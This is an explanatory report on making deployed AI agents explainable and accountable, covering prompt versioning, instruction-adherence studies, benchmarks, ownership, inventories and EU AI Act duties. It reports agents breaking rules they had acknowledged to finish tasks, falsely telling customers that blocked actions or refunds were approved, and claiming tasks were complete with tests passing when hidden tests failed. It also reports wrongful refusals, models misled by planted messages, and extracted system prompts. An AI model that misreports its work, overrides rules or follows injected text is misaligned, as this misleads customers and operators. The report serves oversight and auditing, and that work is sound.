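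Anthropic has since built tools that make changes to Claude Code's system prompt easier to review and audit. It will run a broad set of tests on each affected model for every change to the prompt, and keep testing what each line does. An instruction meant for one model should reach only that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a waiting period and a gradual release. More staff will also use the same version of Claude Code as customers, instead of an internal one.

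Customers still had little information about which configuration they were running. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collects their reactions, including a request that Anthropic at least tell users when the system prompt changes. One user reported that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which are not from the withdrawn line, so both could be right, but outsiders could not check because Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompt. Others noticed that Claude Code passes some of its work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and that only the detailed logs show this. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. These records showed the change in behaviour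 but not its causes. If each session had also recorded its effort level, software version and prompt version, someone could have checked whether the complaints clustered around any of them.

### Pinned versions, snapshots and changelogs

Pinning means choosing an exact version of the model and the prompt, so that neither changes until the operator changes it. Providers usually offer both dated model versions and short names that point to whichever version is current. In *AgentStripes*, a method for rating how well teams have built their agents, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used Claude models as judges, called them by the short name `sonnet`, and recorded only that name. The logs later showed that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written 87 of the 90 answers and Sonnet 5 the other three. An operator should therefore record the version that answered as well as the one it asked for. Pinned versions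 also stop being available when providers retire them.

Next, the harness should store a snapshot for every run. For the refused refund it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version that answered, and the name the shop requested |
| Reasoning effort | High, by the provider's default |
| System prompt | Version 41, hash `9f3c…` |
| Refund rules | Version 12, hash `77ab…` |
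| Tools | Order database 3.2, payment service 5.0 |
| Permissions | Policy card version 8, refunds up to 200 euros |
| Tests and trials | In the trial group for shorter replies |
| Loaded during the run | Help page on returns, Austrian version, at 14:09 |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single comma in the text changes the hash. The shop can store each version of its prompt once and write only the hash into the record of each run, which takes little storage even for millions of runs. Nobody can turn the hash back into the text, so the shop must keep the old versions.

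The harness should take the snapshot when it sends the request to the model. A copy from the team's prompt folder shows what people meant to deploy, which may not be what the agent received. Prompts also contain placeholders, such as the slot for the current date and time in the Fable 5.1 prompt, so the record needs the values that filled them as well as the prompt version.

Snapshots let the shop compare Tuesday's refusal with a payment for the same coffee machine a week earlier. If the prompt changed in between, a program can produce a "diff", which shows only the added and removed words. A diff doesn't show why the words changed, though. When Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the diff contained a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. Two music publishers had sued Anthropic days before, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, but he could not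 confirm a connection from the diff.

The reasons for each change belong in a changelog, with the date, the author, the reviewer and the effect the author expected. This is especially important for prompts because people patch them often. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude. These are snippets that deal with a problem someone noticed after release. Without a note on what each one was for, a later editor can't tell which are safe to delete.

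AgentStripes turns several of these practices into something a team can be marked on. It places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes, using 40 capabilities that language models rate from 0 to 3. Three of them concern configuration:

- The team pins or versions the models and prompts that shape behaviour.
- It gives each release a version and describes the changes.
- It keeps the agent's instructions in one clear place, where they state the rules plainly.

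In the next version of the method, a team will need dated model versions or versioned prompts to score 2 on pinning. To score 3, it must also test the agent's behaviour whenever something changes. If the aim is to explain the agent's actions, a score of 2 should require both. A team that versions its prompts but lets the provider change the model would score 2, yet might still be unable to explain why the agent began refusing refunds overnight.

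These capabilities also carry only 4 of the 78 points of weight. Lacking one of them does not by itself keep an agent at a low level, as lacking a safeguard on risky actions can. That is reasonable for a method concerned mainly with harm. Naik and colleagues, who work at Algen.AI, chose the weights by judgement and have not calibrated them. They tried the method on 30 public projects, using only code and documentation. A second panel of judges with the same evidence gave the same level in 27 of 30 cases, but when the selection of files changed, the levels matched in only 11 of 22. The list of capabilities is more useful than the score, and so is the rule that a result lapses with each new release, because a changed agent needs a new assessment.

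### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

A changelog is complete only if nobody can change the prompt without adding an entry. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, in unrelated answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports such answers to questions about HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. CNBC reproduced the behaviour and asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, and Grok said no. According to Platformer, Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had, and gave her what it presented as the text of the change.

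xAI responded after more than a day, in a statement that VentureBeat prints in full. The company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stop employees from changing prompts without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or print the changed text.

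Grok's two replies contradicted each other, and only the prompt's history could show which was right. xAI could give the time of the change, so it evidently had some record. Its weakness was that staff could skip the required review because the software didn't enforce it. xAI had been warned in February, when an employee changed the prompt so that Grok ignored sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An operator can avoid this by having its agent load prompts only from a store that accepts a new version only after a second person approves it.

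### Which providers publish their prompts

Operators could explain their agents more easily if providers published the parts that providers control. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute checked nine companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their deployed models. The other seven were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

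Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, with dates and earlier versions, and keeps them current. In September 2026 Willison found the prompt for Fable 5.1 there, but none for Claude Code or Cowork. The published prompts don't apply to models that companies use through Anthropic's API. This matters little to a shop that builds its refund agent that way, because it writes its own system prompt. But a company that runs Claude Code depends on a prompt it can't read on Anthropic's site.

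xAI's record is worse. In July 2025, two months after the promise, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a line in the prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line had never appeared in the published versions, which xAI updated by hand. By September 2026 the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no update to the prompts since 18 November 2025, although the code for its coding agent had changed that same month. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted from chatbots, includes one for Grok 4.2, which is missing from the Future of Life Institute's list of what xAI had published. The published text is probably out of date.

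### What to keep private

Companies have sensible reasons not to publish everything. A system prompt may list an agent's tools and the exact wording of its safeguards, which helps an attacker look for ways around them. It may also contain months of work that a competitor could copy. People can also game rules once they know them. If the shop's prompt tells the agent to pass a customer to staff after three returns in a month, a fraudster who knows this can stay under the limit.

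Secrecy is weak protection, however. Trendshift, a site that tracks popular GitHub projects, lists a regularly updated collection of prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude Code, Gemini and others. Extracted text can be wrong, since a model may invent it or find an older prompt online, but an attacker can test whether it is right. An operator should assume that a determined person can get its prompt, and should enforce important limits in software, where they hold even if everyone knows them. The 200 euro ceiling works equally well if the shop publishes it. The fraud signals are worth hiding, and the shop can keep them in a separate service that tells the agent only whether to pass a case to staff.

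None of these reasons applies to visibility inside the organisation. The engineers need the whole snapshot, the head of customer service needs the rules and the reasons for them, and an auditor can read both under a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, providers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do not publish their system prompts, have signed the chapter.

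The shop can also send its auditor the hash of each new prompt on the day the prompt goes live. If it hands over the prompt months later, the auditor can recalculate the hash to see whether anyone has edited the text since. A match proves that the text existed on that day, and the harness's snapshots connect it to a particular run. If the text is short, the shop should add a random string before hashing it, or someone could guess the wording and test the guess. The customer with the coffee machine only needs to know what the returns rule was on that Tuesday and whether the shop has changed it since.

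## Whether agents follow what is written

The snapshot of the refund agent's configuration might show that the agent had the right returns rule, with the right deadline, when it refused the refund for the coffee machine. That would rule out an error in the rules file, but it would not explain the refusal. A written instruction explains an agent's behaviour only if the agent follows it. To find out whether it does, operators have to give the agent tasks where the instruction applies and count how often it complies.

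Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because developers publish their configuration files along with their code.

### What developers put in configuration files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 files written for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, and categorized the contents of a sample of 332. Of these, 75.9% contained instructions about testing, 70.8% covered coding details, 68.1% described the structure of the software, and only 14.8% mentioned security. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) examined 328 CLAUDE.md files from 100 popular projects. It found that 72.6% described the structure of the software, but only 35.4% included testing guidelines. Much of the gap in the testing figures probably arises because the second study categorized section headings, while the first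 categorized the full text, where a line about tests can sit under any heading.

Much of this material describes the project rather than telling the agent what it must or must not do, so a long file can contain few rules that could explain an action.

The files also tend to grow. Of 100 later edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any, so an old rule may well stay in the file next to the one meant to replace it.

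### Six common faults

After their CLAUDE.md study, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of six faults from 14 articles of advice and searched for them in the configuration files of 100 popular projects (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*). They detected two by counting lines and edits. For the other four they used a language model, and one of the researchers checked each case it flagged.

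| Fault | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules repeated from automatic checkers | The file lists formatting rules that a program already checks | 62 | 58 |
| Overlong file | 200 lines or more | 42 | Not needed |
| Instructions for rare tasks | Every session loads text that few sessions need | 35 | 29 |
| Contradictory instructions | The agent cannot follow both | 28 | 16 |
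| File never updated | Nobody has edited it since its creation | 24 | Not needed |
| Unexplained references | The file points to a document without describing what is in it | 16 | 14 |

Only nine files had no flagged fault. One of the contradictions is in the file of a project called Inkline, which gives two different folders for new components. Whichever folder an agent picks, a reader can quote the file to defend or fault the choice.

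Dos Santos and colleagues counted how often projects depart from published advice, some of it from Anthropic and GitHub. They did not run an agent on any of the files or measure any effect on behaviour, so an operator whose file has 250 lines can't cite the study as evidence that the file's length made its agent miss a rule.

The advice to give an agent both an enforced limit and a sentence about it matters less for formatting rules, so the most common fault may not conflict with it. A formatting program can correct the code, so the agent loses little by not knowing the rule, whereas a blocked payment leaves a customer waiting.

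### A test with a marker comment

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran Claude Code in 1,650 sessions, each with one of five programming tasks, to find out what makes an agent follow a rule. In most sessions, the configuration file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for a company audit system. The comment has no effect on the program. In sessions without a configuration file, the agent added it to none of 1,669 functions, so wherever the comment appears, the instruction is the reason.

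McMillan varied four features of the file. These are the results for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the main codebase.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
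| Number of files | One; one plus AGENTS.md; those two plus two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

Length, contradiction, position and number of files had no detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data favour no effect by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The evidence is weaker for position and number of files, and the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six percentage points.

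In every version, the agent left the marker out of about a third or more of the functions, even though the instruction was very simple. Compliance depended much more on the task than on the file. It was 84.4% when the agent built a button, 71.3% when it built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It also varied by model. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%. Newer models may well do better, so an operator should not rely on these percentages, but it should expect its own compliance rate to change when it changes the model or the task.

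The largest effect McMillan reports is a decline in compliance within sessions. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would include the marker fell by about 5.6%. At that rate, 90% compliance (odds of 9 to 1) would fall to about 79% (odds of 3.8 to 1) after 15 more functions.

The measured decline varied by task. Compliance fell steeply while the agent built the analytics page and more slowly while it reorganised the sidebar, but it showed no steady downward trend while the agent added a login system. About two thirds of the sessions had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function, so much of the loss happened early. McMillan had not set out to test for this pattern but noticed it while analysing the results. It appeared again with Opus 4.6 and on a second codebase, but other researchers need to replicate it before anyone relies on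 the figure.

The agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction in about one session in ten, but it still left out the marker in 28% of the functions in those sessions. An agent's acknowledgment of a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule.

### Rules that agents follow without doing better

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai tested whether configuration files help coding agents complete their tasks (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026). They gave four agents 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written such files. They compared the agents' work with no file, with a file written by a model and, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' own file.

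Gloaguen and colleagues report no significant change in task success, although McMillan summarises the result as a fall. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%, but all of these differences could be chance. Model-written files reliably raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

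The costs rose largely because the agents followed the instructions in the files, running more tests and reading more of the code. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. Many files include an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

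This seems to conflict with McMillan's result, where the agent ignored a simple instruction a third of the time. The results may differ because the instructions differ in kind. A named tool helps with the task just when the agent needs it, whereas the marker doesn't help with the task and the agent has to add it to every function. Many business rules are more like the marker. For example, a note for the auditor on every refund doesn't help the customer whose request the agent is handling.

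Anthropic advises developers to keep each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files use more context and reduce adherence. Longer files do use more context, but McMillan found no loss of adherence up to 500 lines. That experiment tested a single rule surrounded by other project text, though, and the result might differ for a file with hundreds of competing rules. Short files also make it easier for people to find contradictions. Of the files that dos Santos and colleagues flagged for contradictory instructions, 81% were also overlong.

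### Business rules at work

A refund agent works with customers, payments and company policy, which is quite different from writing code. In late 2026, several groups published tests of agents in such settings.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools. In each of its 97 scenarios, the agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. For example, the finance procedure requires two signatures on a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so to follow the procedure, the agent has to stop and report back.

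Lee and colleagues found that 12 open models broke a rule in 4.7% of runs on average when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. When the harness urged the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work whenever it stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under this pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample of these cases judged by another model, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it 89% of the time. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason. Ignorance of the rule is therefore a poor default explanation for what an agent did, and so is the rule's presence in the handbook.

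Every scenario set the task against a rule, so these are not rates for ordinary work. They also combine very different models. Without the added pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. The results suggest that the shop should put important rules in the agent's instructions instead of a help page that it fetches. However, Lee and colleagues put the rule in the user's request, not in a system prompt, so the shop would have to test whether its prompt works as well. It should also check whether its harness includes an instruction to keep going until the job is done.

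Agents seem to respect prohibitions more often in tests where following a rule need not conflict with completing the task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the software that companies use to manage customer relationships. Agents passed every check on forbidden actions and protected data in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that included a prohibition. Most failures on those tasks came from agents not doing something they should have done. The refusal of the coffee machine was a failure of this kind, so the shop's tests need to cover wrongful refusals as well as excessive payments.

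An agent can also reach the right outcome without following the required process. *CXBench* (2026) tests seven models on customer service in regulated industries and scores both. In banking, 94.29% of runs had the right outcome, but only 5.71% also followed the process. The size of that gap depends heavily on a language model acting as judge. Across all industries, 466 runs had the right outcome but a faulty process. Fixed rules in code caught 137 of these, and only the judge rejected the other 329. Even the 137 matter to an auditor, because a correct payment made without an identity check is still a breach.

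Enforced constraints do not prevent every failure either. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) covers 19 models and reports that actions against policy were rare, occurring in 13 runs by five models. The more telling failure came after the software had blocked something. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model told the customer that the change had been made. In another task, a model told a customer that the finance department had approved a full refund. The payment software should therefore send both refund confirmations and refusals.

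### When instructions conflict

An agent sometimes breaks one written rule because it is following another. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file. One line required a special key on any request that a program might send twice, to prevent duplicate payments, for example. Another told the agent to implement exactly what each task asked. The tasks did not mention such keys, so the two lines conflicted, which Dhuri had not planned.

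Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with the file. Codex added the key requirement, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because they expected the key. Dhuri accepts that the file's wording supports Codex's reading, since another line told agents to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. Each combination ran only once, so the result doesn't show how often Codex would read the file this way.

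The sources of an agent's input can also conflict with each other. Providers train models to rank these sources, with the operator's system prompt above the user and the user above text from tools. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how well the ranking holds. They gave models simple instructions that could not all be followed, such as five different formats for the names of data fields, and varied where each instruction appeared. They scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

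When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later text, every model from Alibaba's Qwen family followed the later text in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most cases when they acted. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text was in an ordinary user message with a label.

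When two sources conflicted, at most 2.92% of the models' replies flagged the conflict or hedged, by a keyword count. An operator investigating a strange decision should therefore search the full input for competing instructions, because the agent's reply probably won't mention any.

Commercial models handle simple conflicts better but struggle as the number of sources grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, and even leading models got only about 40% right. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 39.5% for GPT-5.4, which scored above 99% on conventional two-level tests. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, but an operator whose agent reads instructions from six places should still be wary of a provider's score on two-level conflicts.

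Products also differ in what they do when a user contradicts written documentation. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user insisted on something that the project's documents contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code did so in none of its six. The sample is small, but an operator could check for the same difference in an afternoon.

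Text from outsiders is the greatest worry because nobody at the company wrote or approved it. In the test on the Era platform, planted Slack messages misled 16 of the 19 models, in 47 of 57 runs. A customer who writes "your colleague already approved this" in a refund request is using much the same tactic.

### What a written rule entitles an operator to claim

If the shop has only a rule and a snapshot that contains it, it can say only that the agent had the instruction. A test allows a stronger claim, such as "this version of the agent followed the deadline rule in 294 of 300 test requests". That claim holds for the model and configuration tested and for requests like those in the test. The test should include long conversations and customers who argue, since compliance may fall in both. To say that the rule caused the behaviour, the shop also needs tests without the rule, like McMillan's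 sessions without a configuration file.

Testing can't establish that an agent will never break a rule. Even if an agent made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a shop with 2,000 requests a month would average 20 breaches a month, which is tolerable for a rule about tone but not for one about who receives a customer's bank details.

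An operator should therefore replace a written rule with an enforced one, or add enforcement to it, when a single breach would do serious harm and software can check the condition. The case for enforcement is stronger if outsiders can get text into what the agent reads, or if breaking the rule would help the agent finish its task.

Enforcing a written rule often takes more than changing a setting. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, compared security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. The controls covered only about 4% to 16% of the rules, depending on how strictly Yan matched the two. For example, a setting can block the command in "do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control covers "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file locations, not file contents. A team can still enforce that rule with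 a separate program that scans for passwords, but Yan did not count such additions.

A reader cannot tell from a rule's wording whether software enforces it. Yan found that rules with "never" and rules with "do not" had matching controls at similar rates, so there is good reason to record how each rule is applied.

The shop could start with the returns deadline. The order database holds the delivery date, so software can check whether a return is on time and block any refusal that wrongly gives lateness as the reason. Damage to the coffee machine is harder to check because someone has to look at the photos. That part of the rule stays in writing, and the shop can have a staff member confirm each refusal that depends on it.

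## Who owns an agent and must answer for it

Somebody at the shop has to decide whether staff will check those refusals, find the hours for it, and answer the customer when a wrong refusal gets through. So far nobody has that job. When the complaint about the coffee machine arrived, the support team asked the engineers, who had written the prompt but knew little about the returns policy. The engineers sent them to the head of customer service, who had approved the policy but had never read the prompt, so each side could have explained only part of the refusal.

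### What an owner owns

Every agent needs one named person who answers for its purpose. That person should be able to say why the agent exists, which decisions it may make, and whether it makes them well enough to keep running. Naming a department instead works poorly, because a question can circulate there for weeks without any one person being at fault for not answering it.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* recommends a written job description for each agent. It covers the agent's purpose and limits, the people who depend on it, and the targets it should meet. Technical and business staff sign it, and a named person keeps it current, with a review every quarter. AWS also warns against choosing targets because they are easy to measure. The refund agent would score well on response time if it refused every request, so its owner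 should also track how many valid refunds it pays.

The owner can't know every part in detail, so other people have to own the individual parts. For the refund agent, the list of parts and their owners might look like this.

| Part | Owner | What that person can explain after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's purpose, and the refund limit | Head of customer service | Why an agent makes this decision at all, and why the limit is 200 euros |
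| Returns deadline and wording of refusals | Legal adviser | What the rule was that day and the reason for it |
| Prompt and harness | Lead engineer | What changed since the agent last paid for the same product |
| Permissions | IT manager | What the agent could reach at that moment |
| Order database | Warehouse manager | Whether the delivery date was right |
| Help pages | Web editor | Why a search could return the Austrian policy |

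In a small shop one person may do three of these jobs. Listing them separately is still useful, because they will probably go to different people as the shop grows.

The owner also needs the authority to stop the agent, which a company can easily overlook if it thinks of ownership as a line on an organisation chart. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, points out that such a chart doesn't control anything. Evidence of oversight consists of a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that makes them step in, the route for escalating a case, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. The shop could let any support employee pause the agent, require a pause if staff overturn more than five refusals in a day, and let only the head of customer service switch it back on. While the agent is off, refund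 requests go to a staff queue. Someone should test this before the launch, because staff will hesitate to pause the agent if doing so strands forty customers mid-conversation.

### The inventory

An April 2026 Credo AI study by Elsayed and Jones examines companies that have lost track of who owns their agents. Tools that need little or no programming let ordinary employees build agents, and some companies have ended up with thousands. The ten practitioners in the study call this agent sprawl. The agents duplicate each other's work, use up resources and run without anyone watching them.

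Almost all the practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that a company must first have an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. "You have to start with a catalog," one said, "because the rest is very complex." An agent card describes one agent, and the inventory lets people find the card. An invented extract from the shop's inventory shows what a few columns can reveal.

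| Agent | Owner | Deputy | Logs in as | Status | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Head of customer service | Support team leader | Its own account | Active | September |
| Supplier price checker | Purchasing manager | None | The purchasing manager | Active | Never |
| Gift finder | Marketing assistant, who left in January | None | The marketing assistant | Unknown | Never |

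If the IT manager closes the former assistant's account, the gift finder stops working, possibly halfway through a customer's order. If the account stays open, the agent keeps using the access rights of someone who has left the company. An agent with its own account avoids both problems but can still run for months with nobody reading its error messages. The shop should therefore search the inventory whenever someone resigns and hand each of their agents to the deputy before the employee's last day. It should pause any agent that has had no owner for, say, two weeks. The person leaving should also write down known faults and open complaints, because the next owner will have to answer for both.

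Agents that nobody has registered are harder to deal with. Software that searches a company's network can find some of them, but Elsayed and Jones say that few monitoring tools reveal how an agent is configured. Strict rules can make the problem worse. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, a report on a conference panel, Akira Bell, the chief information officer of the research company Mathematica, says that staff had come to see governance as an obstacle and that their ways around it "kept me up at night". Her team stopped using the word "governance" and presented the rules as a way to help people get agents working.

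The shop could apply the same idea by making registration the easiest way to get access. An employee would fill in five fields and receive an account for the new agent, and agents could access the order database only through such accounts. This works until an employee gives an agent their own password, because the database then can't distinguish the agent from the employee.

The survey's high ratings for automatic blocking (80.2%) and audit trails (76.1%) suggest that executives would support spending on them. The two ratings differ by only about 15 of the 370 respondents, so I wouldn't rank one measure above the other. Elsayed and Jones also report that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure counts only the top rating and can't be compared with the other two. They do not describe how they found the respondents, and Credo AI sells software for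 this kind of work. The figures show what executives want, but the study did not test whether these measures prevent harm or make an agent easier to explain.

### Permissions that agents inherit

An agent that an employee builds usually runs with that employee's access rights, so it can open whatever they can. Elsayed and Jones call this permission inheritance. One of their interviewees, who works in healthcare, described the consequence. A colleague who is allowed to see patients' health records builds an agent and shares it with someone who isn't. When that person asks the agent a question, it answers from the records. Nobody has stolen a password, and the record system's access list still shows that the second person has no access.

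The same thing can happen between agents, when one with few permissions queries one with many. And an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to everything its creator was entitled to open, which may be far more than the agent needed.

Suppose a nurse may open the staff rota and the stock list, and a doctor may open the rota and the patient records. Through an agent that runs with the doctor's rights, the nurse can also reach the patient records. If the agent fetched only what both people may open, it would give the nurse only the rota. That check suits an assistant that answers questions for staff, but it would not work for the refund agent, because no customer has the right to make payments from the shop's account. An agent like that needs its own user account, with as few rights as its job allows.

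Inherited permissions also make access logs misleading. If the doctor's agent uses the doctor's login, the record system will probably show that the doctor opened a file at 14:10, when the doctor was at lunch and the nurse was asking the agent a question. Anyone investigating the leak would start with the wrong person. If the agent has its own account and the log also records who was using it, investigators can find the right conversation.

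### Chains of agents

Agents also call other agents. Suppose the shop's refund agent passes messages in French to a translation agent that the marketing team built, and the translation agent uses an outside dictionary service. A dependency graph shows each agent or service as a point and each connection as an arrow.

- Refund agent → order database
- Refund agent → payment service
- Refund agent → translation agent → dictionary service

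Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted such graphs to judge the "blast radius" of a failure, meaning everything it could affect. The shop follows the arrows forwards to find out what an attacker could reach through the refund agent, and backwards to find out who would be harmed by a fault in the translation agent.

The graph helps with explanations for the same reason. Suppose marketing tells the translation agent to shorten long messages, and it cuts the sentence with the delivery date from a French customer's message. The refund agent then refuses a valid return. The refund agent's own prompt, rules and permissions are the same as last week, so comparing them would not reveal the cause. The graph shows that the message passed through another team's agent, and the inventory shows whom to ask.

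A graph drawn from settings shows only the connections set up in advance. Agents can also connect to new tools and other agents while they run, so the shop should compare the graph now and then with its records of actual runs. The graph also leaves out connections between other companies. One practitioner worried about an outside company's agent that has access to a fourth or fifth company's systems without authorisation. The shop would see only the outside company's agent, and would have to ask that company about the other systems.

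### Who controls which part

Several companies usually contribute to an agent, even one that calls no other agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Almost all the agents used GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

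Eight of the fields concerned safety, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Information was most often missing for products that automate business tasks, the kind an operator is most likely to buy.

| Type of agent | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
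| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. For the other agents, public documentation covered at most the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues consider this a serious gap because testing the model alone doesn't cover the rest of the agent.

A blank entry means the researchers found no public information. The company may have run tests and kept them private, or may show them to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments, and the data are now almost a year old. A buyer can use the eight fields as a list of what to ask for.

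HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers, shares control of its AI agents with the businesses that use them. Its Breeze product lets a business create agents by filling in fields in a ready-made prompt. HubSpot's software picks the model automatically, always from OpenAI. The business decides which events start the agent and whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer's record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot has had an outside company test the product's security, but does not publish the methods or results.

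If a Breeze agent wrongly refused a customer, OpenAI would know about the model but not the business's rules. HubSpot would know the template and which model it had picked, and the business would know what it had typed into the fields. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business. They say neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. ChatGPT Agent is different because OpenAI supplies both the model and the software around it, and can see how people use it.

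The split also affects the authority to stop an agent. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act by themselves, including Breeze. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all of its agents or withdraw one completely. An owner should find out how an agent can be stopped before signing the contract, because much of the owner's job depends on being able to stop it.

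### Who can demand an explanation by law

In the EU, the main law is the AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission publishes online article by article. Its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include some parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A summary in the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of those uses. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent the shop used to screen job applicants would be.

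*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles that matter most for explaining an agent now apply as follows.

| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The company that supplies the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
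| 13 | Instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and logs and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output | The company that supplies the system | The same dates |
| 26 | Competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, and notice to the people affected | The operator | The same dates |
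| 86 | An explanation to a person affected by a decision, for most Annex III uses | The operator | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The Act calls the company that supplies the system its "provider", which need not be the company that trained the model. A shop that built its own hiring agent on a rented model would probably count as both provider and operator and owe all four duties.

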